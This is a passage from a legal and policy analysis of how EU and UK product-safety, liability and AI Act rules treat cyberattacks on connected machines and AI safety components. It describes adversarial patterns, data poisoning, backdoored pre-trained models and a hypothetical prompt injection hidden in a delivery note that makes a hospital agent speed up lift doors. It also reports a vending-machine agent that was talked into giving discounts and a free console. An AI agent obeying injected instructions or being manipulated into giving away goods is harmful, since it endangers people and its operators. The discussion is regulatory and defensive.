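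When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the relevant product safety requirements, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". If the injured person shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes a defect, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The safety regulations described above therefore affect compensation as well as sales.

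A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. But this defence is not available if the defect comes from a lack of software updates necessary to maintain safety and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. The duty to supply updates comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, not the directive, and the Act's recitals refer to liability for missing security updates.

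Article 13 covers attackers, although it refers only to third parties. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced. The manufacturer may try to recover the money from the attacker, but it bears the loss if the attacker cannot be found or cannot pay.

### An injury in the warehouse

Suppose a manufacturer supplies a robot in March 2027 with the same factory password as every other unit. In 2028, an intruder uses the password to raise its detection threshold, and the robot crushes a worker's leg.

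The worker does not have to be a customer of the manufacturer to claim compensation. If an accident insurer has already paid, the claim may pass to the insurer under national law. The warehouse company cannot claim for its damaged racks under the directive, which does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

The worker could argue that the threshold was safety-critical data and lacked the protection that section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation requires. If the court agrees, it presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with such a defect, which seems likely here. The manufacturer cannot reduce its payment by arguing that the intruder also caused the injury.

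But an attack does not by itself prove a defect. If the robots had individual passwords and signed updates, and the intruder succeeded only by bribing two warehouse employees, the court might decide that the robots offered all the security anyone was entitled to expect. Article 13 would then not help the worker, because it applies only if there is a defect.

The poster is a harder case because the worker would have to show that a safe robot would have resisted it, and no detector resists every pattern. A stronger argument might be that the robot's design is defective, because the manufacturer let a person's safety depend on one camera when a scanner was available. The manufacturer might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude that defence, and it would be difficult to maintain after years of published attacks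 on detectors.

Evidence may be hard to obtain in all these cases because the manufacturer holds the logs and the detector's test results. If the worker presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This might help if the poster has disappeared but the camera images still exist.

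Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the wireless software in 2030, the manufacturer supplies a correction, and the warehouse fails to install it. If an attacker then exploits the flaw, it matters when the defect arose. A programming error that was already in the robot in 2027 may count as an original defect even though nobody knew of it. In that case the warehouse is a third party, and its failure to install the update does not reduce the worker's compensation. If the robot became unsafe only because attackers' methods improved later, the manufacturer has a better defence, because it supplied the update and could not force the warehouse to install it. The courts will have to decide where to draw the line between these cases.

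A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The worker also has to sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company. A robot with five years of support could therefore still lead to a claim in its ninth year.

The date of supply also determines which law applies. If the warehouse bought half its robots in October 2026 and half in March 2027, two workers injured in the same way on the same day in 2028 could have different rights. A worker injured by a robot bought in October 2026 would have to rely on national law based on the 1985 directive.

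Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. Unlike the three regulations, a directive does not give an injured person a direct claim against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might have a claim against the state for failing to act. Until every country has passed its law, the same accident could have different legal consequences in different member states.

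### Separate rules in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, different laws govern the security and the safety of consumer products. The security rules, based on the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, have applied since 29 April 2024. They prohibit universal default passwords and require manufacturers to state how people can report security flaws and how long the product will receive security updates. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require consumer products to be safe but do not mention cybersecurity.

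The British security rules apply whether or not a product is dangerous. A connected lamp with the password "admin" breaks them even if nobody could use it to hurt anyone. Conversely, a robot mower with individual passwords might meet all three requirements and still accept a forged update that disables its emergency stop. The authorities would then have to rely on safety law. They could argue that it implicitly covers cyber risks, as the European Commission did in 2020 for the EU directive on which Britain's 2005 safety regulations are based.

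A ban on default passwords also does not cover the flaw in the children's smartwatch, whose server let strangers in without any login. But the British rules are short, compliance is easy to check, and they took effect more than three and a half years before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. A small importer can find out in an afternoon whether a product has a universal password, while assessing all the risks of a connected product takes much longer.

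The warehouse robot is outside the security rules because it is not a consumer product. The British machinery regulations of 2008 implement the old EU directive, which requires control systems to withstand external influences but does not mention malicious ones. A manufacturer that sells the same robot in both markets will probably build it to the EU requirements, so British workers may benefit from them anyway.

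### Can one assessment keep pace with attackers?

Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI has already overtaken the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer assesses a product before placing it on the market and must reassess it only after a substantial modification. If a new AI tool can find flaws that nobody could find before, the product becomes easier to attack even though it hasn't changed. The CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares compliance, then describes a level of security the product no longer has.

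He thinks only some parts of the act fail. If AI tools find far more flaws than before, manufacturers can still set priorities and document their reasons, because the act is based on risk and does not require products to be free of flaws. The parts he thinks fail assume that a product's known vulnerabilities are a good guide to the ones attackers will find, that attacks are rare enough to stand out, and that manufacturers can supply fixes before attackers strike.

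His main evidence for the last point is a collection of 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and to zero in 2025. The direction is worrying, but the figures may exaggerate the fall. They include only flaws that have an exploit, so they do not show that attackers exploit the typical flaw immediately. If the years refer to publication, the recent figures are also biased toward short times, because a flaw published in 2025 and first exploited in 2028 cannot be in the data yet.

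The evidence on AI tools is mixed too. In an April 2024 study that Mayoral-Vilches cites, an AI agent exploited 87 per cent of 15 real flaws when given a description of each, but only 7 per cent without one. This suggests that publishing a flaw helped attackers much more than the tool's own ability to search for flaws did. Newer models are probably better at searching, and he points out that even a modest success rate matters if a tool is cheap and runs constantly.

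Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous assessment, in which AI agents repeatedly test a product with current attack methods and help to defend it. In his tests on two robots, an attacking agent achieved 79 per cent of its goals against an unprotected humanoid robot and 75 per cent against an unprotected lawnmower. When the robots ran the Robot Immune System, a protective program that includes an AI defender, it achieved 14 and 8 per cent. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops both this program and the attacking tool, so the company would profit from the rule he proposes. This conflict of interest does not refute his argument, but independent testers should repeat the comparison before anyone bases a law on it. He also acknowledges that an AI defender gives attackers something new to attack, and that people still have to supervise it.

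The best reply to his objection is that a manufacturer's duties continue after the first assessment. Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to update the risk assessment as appropriate during the support period, taking into account vulnerabilities it learns of and relevant information from others. Annex I requires regular security tests. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that the product no longer meets the requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product. A new attack tool that takes over the warehouse robot would be such a reason, even if nobody had modified the robot.

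These duties contradict the claim that the law ignores everything that happens after the sale, but they do less to address the problem of speed. The act does not specify how often "regular" tests must take place or how capable the simulated attacker must be. A manufacturer could repeat the same test with the same old tool every year and find nothing. Standards could fix this without requiring an AI defender in every product. For example, they could require a test with current tools every three months and after any major advance in attack methods. In a related proposal, Mayoral-Vilches suggests that authorities define and regularly update the attacker capabilities against which manufacturers assess their products.

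Finding flaws faster does not by itself lead to faster corrections. Even if an AI tool finds a flaw in the robot's detector and writes the correction within an hour, the manufacturer still has to repeat the 50 days of safety tests. Until those tests are finished, the workers depend on the separate scanner, if the robot has one.

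## The cybersecurity requirement of the EU AI Act

The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act deal with attacks on products in general. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024, adds a requirement to protect certain AI systems against attack. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants and some AI that protects people from dangerous products. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack to an appropriate degree.

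The main example here is an invented lift, which is now a better example than the warehouse robot because an amendment in July 2026 removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. A camera above the lift's doors films the gap between them, and a learned model, the door monitor, stops the lift from leaving when a person or object is in the way. The monitor can recognise a scarf or a dog lead caught in the doors, whereas thin objects like these can slip between the light beams that many lifts use to detect obstructions. The lift's computer is connected to the manufacturer, which sends it updates.

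### How a safety component makes AI high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Section A of the act's Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an independent body to assess the product. EU law requires such an assessment for every new lift.

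*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. The recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, add that systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation do not perform a safety function.

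Suppose the lift contains three models. The door monitor qualifies as a safety component because its purpose is safety. A model that predicts where the next passenger will call from does not qualify, since a wrong prediction only makes someone wait. A third model, which adjusts door speed for comfort, probably qualifies if it can slam the doors on someone's hand, because its failure would endanger people. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the classification just by calling a model a comfort feature.

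The definition applies to each component separately, so it suits faults better than attacks. If an intruder could get from the floor prediction program to the door monitor through a shared computer, the prediction model would probably still not count as a safety component, even though it provided the way in. The manufacturer would have to deal with this route when securing the monitor.

A high-risk classification does not always lead to an independent assessment. Some product laws provide for one but let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their products themselves. The recitals of the Omnibus confirm that this option remains for products that contain high-risk AI.

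### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 begins with a general rule for high-risk AI. A system has to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate level", and its performance on all three counts must stay consistent over its whole lifecycle. Customer demand for products that work may already push companies to meet this standard, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) cites the European Commission's argument that a legal requirement forces substandard companies to improve.

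The provider, the company that sells the AI system under its own name, chooses the accuracy measure. Nolte and colleagues point out that this choice also affects how robust a model appears, because researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy with and without a disturbance. Suppose a test of the door monitor contains 10,000 images, of which 100 show something caught in the doors. Without an attack, the monitor misses one of the 100 and makes no other mistakes. Under attack, it misses 60. Its overall accuracy falls only from 99.99 to 99.40 per cent, but its miss rate rises from 1 to 60 per cent. A provider that reported only overall accuracy could make a dangerous weakness look trivial.

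For robustness, the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this. Providers of systems that keep learning after the sale must also deal with feedback loops, in which a model's outputs distort the data it learns from later.

Paragraph 5, the cybersecurity rule, requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. This clearly covers a stranger who sticks a computed pattern on the lift's doors or logs in with a stolen password. The rule is less clear about a maintenance technician who uses a valid password to switch off the monitor. The technician is authorised to enter the system but not to switch off the monitor, so a court could decide either way.

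Technical measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A lift in an unattended car park gives an attacker more time alone with the doors than one in a guarded museum. A monitor that protects people from strangulation by a caught scarf needs more protection than one that only protects them from a gentle bump.

The paragraph then requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues read these as examples, so a provider cannot ignore an attack merely because it is not listed.

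The article does not define what makes a vulnerability AI-specific. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the model was replaced by a program with fixed, human-written rules. The pattern on the doors exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because light beams would not react to it. A factory password is an ordinary vulnerability, because an intruder could use it whatever program the lift runs. The installation of unsigned updates is also an ordinary vulnerability, even if an attacker uses it to install a poisoned model. The manufacturer has to deal with all three, but the list of attacks is a useful guide only to the first.

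### Risk management and residual risk

The meaning of "appropriate" depends largely on Article 9, which requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them, tests the system and repeats the process as new information arrives. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 8 also requires the provider to consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

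Nolte and colleagues conclude that the act cannot require complete resistance to attacks, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. The provider also has to balance the measures against one another, so it would have to weigh any gain from adversarial training against the resulting loss of accuracy. Article 9 does not set a number for the acceptable risk.

The level of security the monitor needs also depends on the rest of the product. Suppose the manufacturer adds a force sensor that stops the lift when something pulls on the doors. A successful attack on the monitor is then much less likely to lead to an injury, so a lower level may be appropriate. Without the sensor, the monitor would need more security than today's defences may be able to provide. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) is meant to support this part of the act.

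### "By definition, not safe"

Jugel is a legal officer at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to implement the act. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, her slides for a 2025 webinar of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, she describes a high-risk system as "by definition, not safe" under the act if it is "not cybersecure". She calls this approach a paradigm shift and tells organisations to treat cybersecurity as an integral part of developing an AI system.

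This sentence does not appear in the act, and whether it is correct depends on what "not cybersecure" means. If it means that the system's cybersecurity is below the appropriate level, the system breaches a mandatory requirement and can reasonably be called unsafe under the act. If it means that the system is vulnerable to some attack, the conclusion is wrong, because it would make every learned model unsafe and leave the Article 9 rule that accepts residual risk with no purpose. The strict and moderate readings of "precondition" differ in the same way.

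Even the moderate reading uses a broad idea of safety. The act also protects fundamental rights, so a recruitment program that an attacker can manipulate would be unsafe in Jugel's sense, even though nobody gets hurt. If safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, her statement applies better to the lift than to the recruitment program.

An engineer has to assess the lift's safety to find out whether the door monitor is secure enough, because the level of security it needs depends on how badly a successful attack could hurt someone and on whether the force sensor would prevent the injury. The statement also oversimplifies the order of the work by suggesting that the engineer can first establish that the monitor is insecure and then conclude that the lift is unsafe.

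An official's slides don't bind a court. But a breach of Article 15 could help an injured person claim compensation, because it could trigger the new Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective.

### Deliberate and accidental causes

The AI Act puts accidental disturbance under robustness and deliberate interference under cybersecurity. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a system of security certificates, defines cybersecurity to include both. According to Nolte and colleagues, this creates a conflict, because Article 42 of the AI Act lets a certificate under the 2019 law count towards the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. A certificate for the lift might therefore cover accidental faults that the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness, and it is unclear how the manufacturer could use that part.

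They trace the split to the drafting of the AI Act. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines included resistance to attacks in "technical robustness", and a 2020 Commission white paper placed it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's first draft of the act, in 2021, moved resistance to attacks to cybersecurity. One recital of the final act still includes resistance to attacks under "technical robustness".

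Under this division, the act's wording is oddly stricter for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental causes but only "resilient" to attacks. If a child puts a colourful sticker on the lift's door for fun and the monitor stops recognising scarves, this is a robustness problem, so the stricter wording applies. The weaker wording would apply if a saboteur chose the same sticker for its effect on the monitor, because that would be a cybersecurity problem.

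Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have set a weaker requirement for attacks than for faults because a provider has less control over attackers than over faults in its own system. This is convincing for a worn cable but less so for a scene that no developer imagined, and some defences against attackers, such as individual passwords, are entirely under the provider's control. The two requirements probably differ little in practice, since Articles 8 and 9 apply to both. The manufacturer would do best to meet the stricter requirement for the sticker, because it cannot know in advance who will put the sticker there.

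### Organisational measures, systems and "model flaws"

For robustness, Article 15 requires "technical and organisational measures", but for cybersecurity it mentions only technical solutions. Other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both kinds for security. One organisational measure is a rule that two employees must approve each use of the key that signs the lift's updates. Without such a rule, one dishonest employee could sign a poisoned model. According to Nolte and colleagues, it is unclear whether the act implicitly requires organisational measures for cybersecurity. They note that companies that use high-risk AI must take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use. This helps in the building where the lift operates but does not protect the key at the manufacturer's office.

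Article 15 also applies to whole AI systems, while machine-learning researchers mostly test models. The lift's AI system includes the camera, the network connection and the programs that prepare the images and act on the results. Nolte and colleagues interpret the article as requiring the provider to assess each component and then combine the assessments.

Assessing components separately is a sensible start, but combining the results can be misleading. In the earlier calculation for the warehouse robot, someone who monitored each channel separately would hardly have noticed an attack that defeated both. Separate assessments can also overstate the danger, as when ordinary code kept a simulated car in its lane after an attack had changed its model's output. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that components can depend on one another and recommend a formal description of how to evaluate a whole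 system. For the lift, testers would also have to attack the finished product with its doors moving.

The term "model flaws" is harder to apply. The other entries on the list are attacks, but a flaw is something an attack might exploit. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programming error, but adversarial examples work on models that have no such error. Nolte and colleagues propose to read the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading gives the term a purpose, but it is so broad that providers still would not know when they have done enough.

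The requirement to perform "consistently" has a similar problem. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variation over time could count as consistent. A door monitor that, under attack, missed 60 of 100 caught scarves every month would pass that test, so consistency is of little use without an appropriate level of performance. Because better attacks keep appearing, providers that must maintain cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle may also have to update a model that still works exactly as it did on the day of sale.

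### AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human supervision, often by using other programs. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, is poorly suited to agents. They consider accuracy, consistency and robustness the wrong concepts for measuring an agent's performance, although they see robustness as the closest fit. They also find that relatively little of the act addresses malicious misuse. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further and requires extensive measures against misuse.

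One example is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business in an office. Employees got steep discounts by asking for them, and a later version of the agent gave away a games console at a newspaper's offices. The customers were allowed to talk to the agent, and they had not tampered with any data or broken into a computer, so it is hard to call them "unauthorised third parties". None of the attacks listed in Article 15 describes exactly what they did.

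A vending machine agent would not normally be high-risk, but a similar problem could affect the lift. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book lifts for its delivery robots, and someone hides an instruction in a delivery note. The agent then orders the lift to switch to a goods mode in which the doors close faster. The door monitor has not malfunctioned, and the agent has permission to give the command. The most effective protection would be to deny the agent access to the goods mode, but the list in Article 15 covers attacks on data, models and inputs, not an agent's permissions.

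Article 15 could still cover a hidden instruction as an input designed to make a model err, and providers must also consider attacks that the article does not list. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents are not high-risk. If the hospital's agent is not high-risk, Article 15 applies to the lift's monitor but not to the agent that received the false instruction.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts towards Article 15

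The lift is also a product with digital elements, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies to it. To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of that act lets a manufacturer meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. The product and the manufacturer's processes must fulfil its essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity must show that they achieve the protection Article 15 requires. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing its effect.

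The rule applies only as far as the declaration covers the requirements. If the lift's manufacturer shows that it signs its updates and gives each lift its own password, this counts towards Article 15. If the manufacturer has not dealt with patterns that fool the door monitor, the declaration does not count towards that part. The rule also covers only cybersecurity, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately.

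One assessment can cover both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Jugel describes the AI Act's procedure as the default. For AI in products such as lifts, the AI Act refers to the procedure in the product's own law, so the independent body that assesses the lift also examines the AI and the cybersecurity. Most other connected products need no outside check under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a high-risk AI door monitor can also lead to stricter scrutiny of the lift's ordinary cybersecurity.

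An exception covers products that need a stricter assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act but would qualify for self-assessment under the AI Act. The stricter procedure still applies to their cybersecurity.

The independent bodies also need to be ready in time. Under the Omnibus, bodies approved under existing product laws may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to lifts. To continue, they need approval under the AI Act, and they would need staff who can judge whether a test of a learned model was demanding enough.

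### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 does not specify how a provider should test a door monitor or what result is good enough. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard for this purpose, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. The draft of May 2026, prEN 18282, covers AI-specific weaknesses and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A lift could fully meet this standard and still have a factory password that lets an intruder control the doors.

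The draft takes a provider through a series of steps. The examples in the table apply them to the lift.

| Step in the draft | Example for the lift |
|---|---|
| Determine the circumstances | Strangers are alone with the doors at night |
| Identify vulnerabilities | The monitor builds on another company's pre-trained model |
| Identify threats | Someone puts a computed pattern on the doors |
| Determine the risks | A passenger could be dragged by a caught scarf |
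| Select measures | A force sensor stops the lift |
| Test | Informed testers try to hide a scarf from the monitor |
| Document | The instructions tell the owner to remove stickers |

For each type of attack in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It defines a "control" as a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack. The force sensor fits this definition because it limits the harm when the model fails, although it does nothing to protect the model. The draft also has a clause on generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention.

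According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. It links each measure to the vulnerabilities and threats the measure is meant to address, and requires tests and documentation. The tests include attacks on the model, attempts to extract confidential information, and red-team tests, in which specialists combine several attacks as a real attacker might. The draft also covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which can determine a test's result, and events during the product's life that require new tests.

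The acceptance criteria are unlikely to include a fixed pass mark such as a 90 per cent success rate. The clause on them takes up less than a page, and the introduction describes an approach that depends on each system's purpose and surroundings. This makes sense for a standard that covers both lifts and recruitment programs, but two providers could apply the same clause to similar lifts and accept different levels of risk.

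The introduction also recognises that some defences are not mature or available for every AI system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. For the lift, the provider could use a force sensor instead of a model that resists every pattern, and the sensor would probably be safer. But a provider could also choose a weak input monitor and defend it with a long report, so the quality of the assessment depends on whether someone competent examines the reasons.

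The draft's definitions leave two further problems. The draft defines an adversarial example as containing a "small" disturbance, which describes a barely visible change to an image better than a large poster. The definition of model evasion is wide enough to cover the poster, so a provider should not use the first definition to exclude it. The draft also expresses cybersecurity risk as a combination of an incident's probability and the size of the loss or disruption. Here again, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a deliberate attack from past experience. A note to the definition refers to harm to an organisation, but the person with the scarf is a passenger, whose safety the draft leaves to the overall risk management process.

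The draft goes beyond the wording of Article 15 by including organisational measures in its scope. An annex recommends controls such as an AI management system, but it is only informative, so a provider does not have to follow the annex to comply with the standard.

### What happens after the enquiry

DIN published the draft in Germany on 15 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website on standards, lists it as still under development. The members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a second, formal vote after revising the text. But according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), standards for the AI Act can skip that vote if the first one is positive. Comments are then left for the next version.

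If prEN 18282 takes this route, providers will get a standard sooner, but it may contain errors that reviewers have already reported. For example, a reviewer might object that the definition of an adversarial example does not fit posters. The first edition could keep the definition anyway, and providers might design their tests around it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard after publication to check that it accurately reflects the act, and only then can the Official Journal cite it. Until the Journal cites it, a provider can use the draft as a guide but still has to show on its own that it meets Article 15.

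The first standard to complete this process, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that providers must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. No harmonised standard yet covers how to test a model against attacks.

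ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published a separate standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to the end of their life. The Commission's request for AI Act standards went to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, so following EN 304 223 does not by itself create a presumption that a product meets Article 15. The standard can still help a provider organise its defences while prEN 18282 is unfinished.

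### Dates and products already on sale

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the new dates and the dates for the two other laws.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
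| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products such as lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

The lift's manufacturer must therefore comply with the Cyber Resilience Act almost eight months before Article 15 applies. Much of the work on passwords and updates will count towards both, but the manufacturer may not yet know which tests the final standard will require for the door monitor.

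Products already on sale get more time under the AI Act than under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the AI Act goes by when the first unit of a model was sold rather than when each unit was sold. If a manufacturer sells one lift of a certain model in July 2028, it can still sell that model in 2035 without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same.

A significant change to the design ends this exemption, which could discourage improvements. Retraining the door monitor to resist a newly published pattern might count as such a change, and the manufacturer would then have to make the whole AI system comply with the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act limits this problem, because it still requires the manufacturer to deal with known vulnerabilities in every lift sold after its main duties take effect.

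The Commission may also narrow Article 15 for some products before it applies. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws already provide equal or better protection, so that providers need not meet the same requirement twice. It may limit requirements only if the overall level of protection stays the same. One of the harder questions will be whether a general rule against tampering gives equal protection from poisoned training data.

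### The new treatment of machinery

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but Article 15 no longer applies directly to that AI. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational safety in Europe, explains that the change was meant to avoid overlapping rules by relying on the machinery sector's own law.

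The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards under the Machinery Regulation address AI, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act that cover the same requirements. Once finished, prEN 18282 could therefore still be useful to a robot manufacturer.

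From January 2027 until then, the Machinery Regulation's general rules on corruption and foreseeable attacks apply without a list of AI-specific attacks. They may require action against a poster in the aisle, but they give less guidance on poisoned data.

The maker of the warehouse robot may never have to meet the additional requirements. They cover only high-risk AI, and AI in machinery is high-risk only if the law requires an independent assessment. For the robot, that depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". On the literal reading discussed earlier, the robot would need no independent assessment, so its AI would not be high-risk. The additional requirements would then not apply to the camera-only robot, even though only its detector stops it from hitting a worker.

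## Vehicle and medical device regulation

A European carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model, whereas the maker of the warehouse robot may be able to assess its own product. In the United States, many medical devices likewise need clearance or approval from the FDA. Regulators in both sectors have made security a condition of that permission.

This section uses two hypothetical products as examples. One is a car that brakes automatically when a learned model detects a pedestrian in its camera images. The other is a hospital triage model that moves chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. If the model misses a collapsed lung, the patient may wait hours for treatment.

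### Two approvals for one car

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the current text of a 2021 rule from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. It covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle security company VicOne, the rule has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

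The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find, rate and treat the risk of attacks. It must show an approval authority, or a testing organisation working for the authority, that these processes cover development, production and the years after production ends. They must also cover risks from suppliers, such as the company that trained the pedestrian detector. The certificate lasts three years at most.

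The carmaker then applies for approval of the vehicle type. It submits a description of the car's systems and connections, its risk assessment, the protective measures it chose and its own test results. The authority checks these documents and tests a vehicle, either alone or with the carmaker. For instance, if the carmaker rated forged updates as a high risk, the testers might try to install an altered detector file.

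The testers examine only a sample of the measures, and the regulation requires them to focus on risks that the carmaker rated as high. They may look at other risks too, but they are less likely to test for an attack that the carmaker overlooked or played down.

The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not protected the car against the risks it identified, has not tested enough, or has not supplied enough information. It must also refuse if the risk assessment is not "exhaustive". If that word is taken literally, nobody could prove that an assessment meets the standard, for the same reason that nobody can show that an attack tree is complete.

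A carmaker might apply for approval in the country with the most lenient authority. To limit this, authorities must upload their assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database before granting their first approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment, and a UN working group settles disagreements about how to interpret the criteria.

Suppose a researcher finds, three years after the car goes on sale, that anyone can change the detector's threshold through the diagnostic port. The carmaker must already be monitoring its cars for such weaknesses, and it must deal with this one "within a reasonable timeframe". It must also report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year, or more often if relevant. The authority can demand a remedy and, if the response is insufficient, withdraw the management certificate. The carmaker may then also lose its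 vehicle approvals.

Annual reporting is slow compared with the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline for reporting an exploited vulnerability. But the management system has to cover a vehicle type until the last car of that type is off the road, possibly decades after the sale, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires support only for the product's expected period of use. However, withdrawing an approval mainly threatens future sales, so this sanction is much weaker once the carmaker has stopped building the model.

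### A pedestrian in a patterned jacket

An annex to Regulation 155 lists more than 60 examples of threats and attack methods that every carmaker must consider. None mentions an attack on a machine-learning model, but several cover ways to tamper with one. These include forged updates, software manipulated before the update process begins, false settings for key functions such as the brakes, and supplied hardware or software designed to enable an attack. The last of these could include a pre-trained detector with a backdoor.

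The list also includes abuse of access rights by staff. Article 15 of the AI Act refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear whether it covers staff.

A jacket with a computed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector is harder to classify. The nearest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. UNECE's example of the second is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Like the magnet, the jacket causes the car to act on wrong information without anyone breaking into its software. But the magnet makes the sensor give a false reading, whereas the camera records the jacket correctly and the model misinterprets the image. The regulation also defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a carmaker could argue that a jacket threatens no component.

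The better reading is that the carmaker has to consider the jacket anyway, because the risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk" besides those on the list. But the annex gives the carmaker little guidance on what to do. The measure it lists against sensor interference is to secure systems that have remote access, which would not affect the jacket. Its measure against falsified driving data is more useful. It recommends comparing data from different sources, which on the car could be the camera and a radar.

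UNECE can add to the list. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a 2024 amendment to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals. The current examples are false messages between vehicles and false satellite navigation signals, and a printed pattern could easily be added to them.

The AI Act does not fill this gap directly. It lists cars in Section B of Annex I, which now also includes machinery, so Article 15's requirements do not apply to the pedestrian detector unless lawmakers add them to vehicle law.

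### Software updates and driverless vehicles

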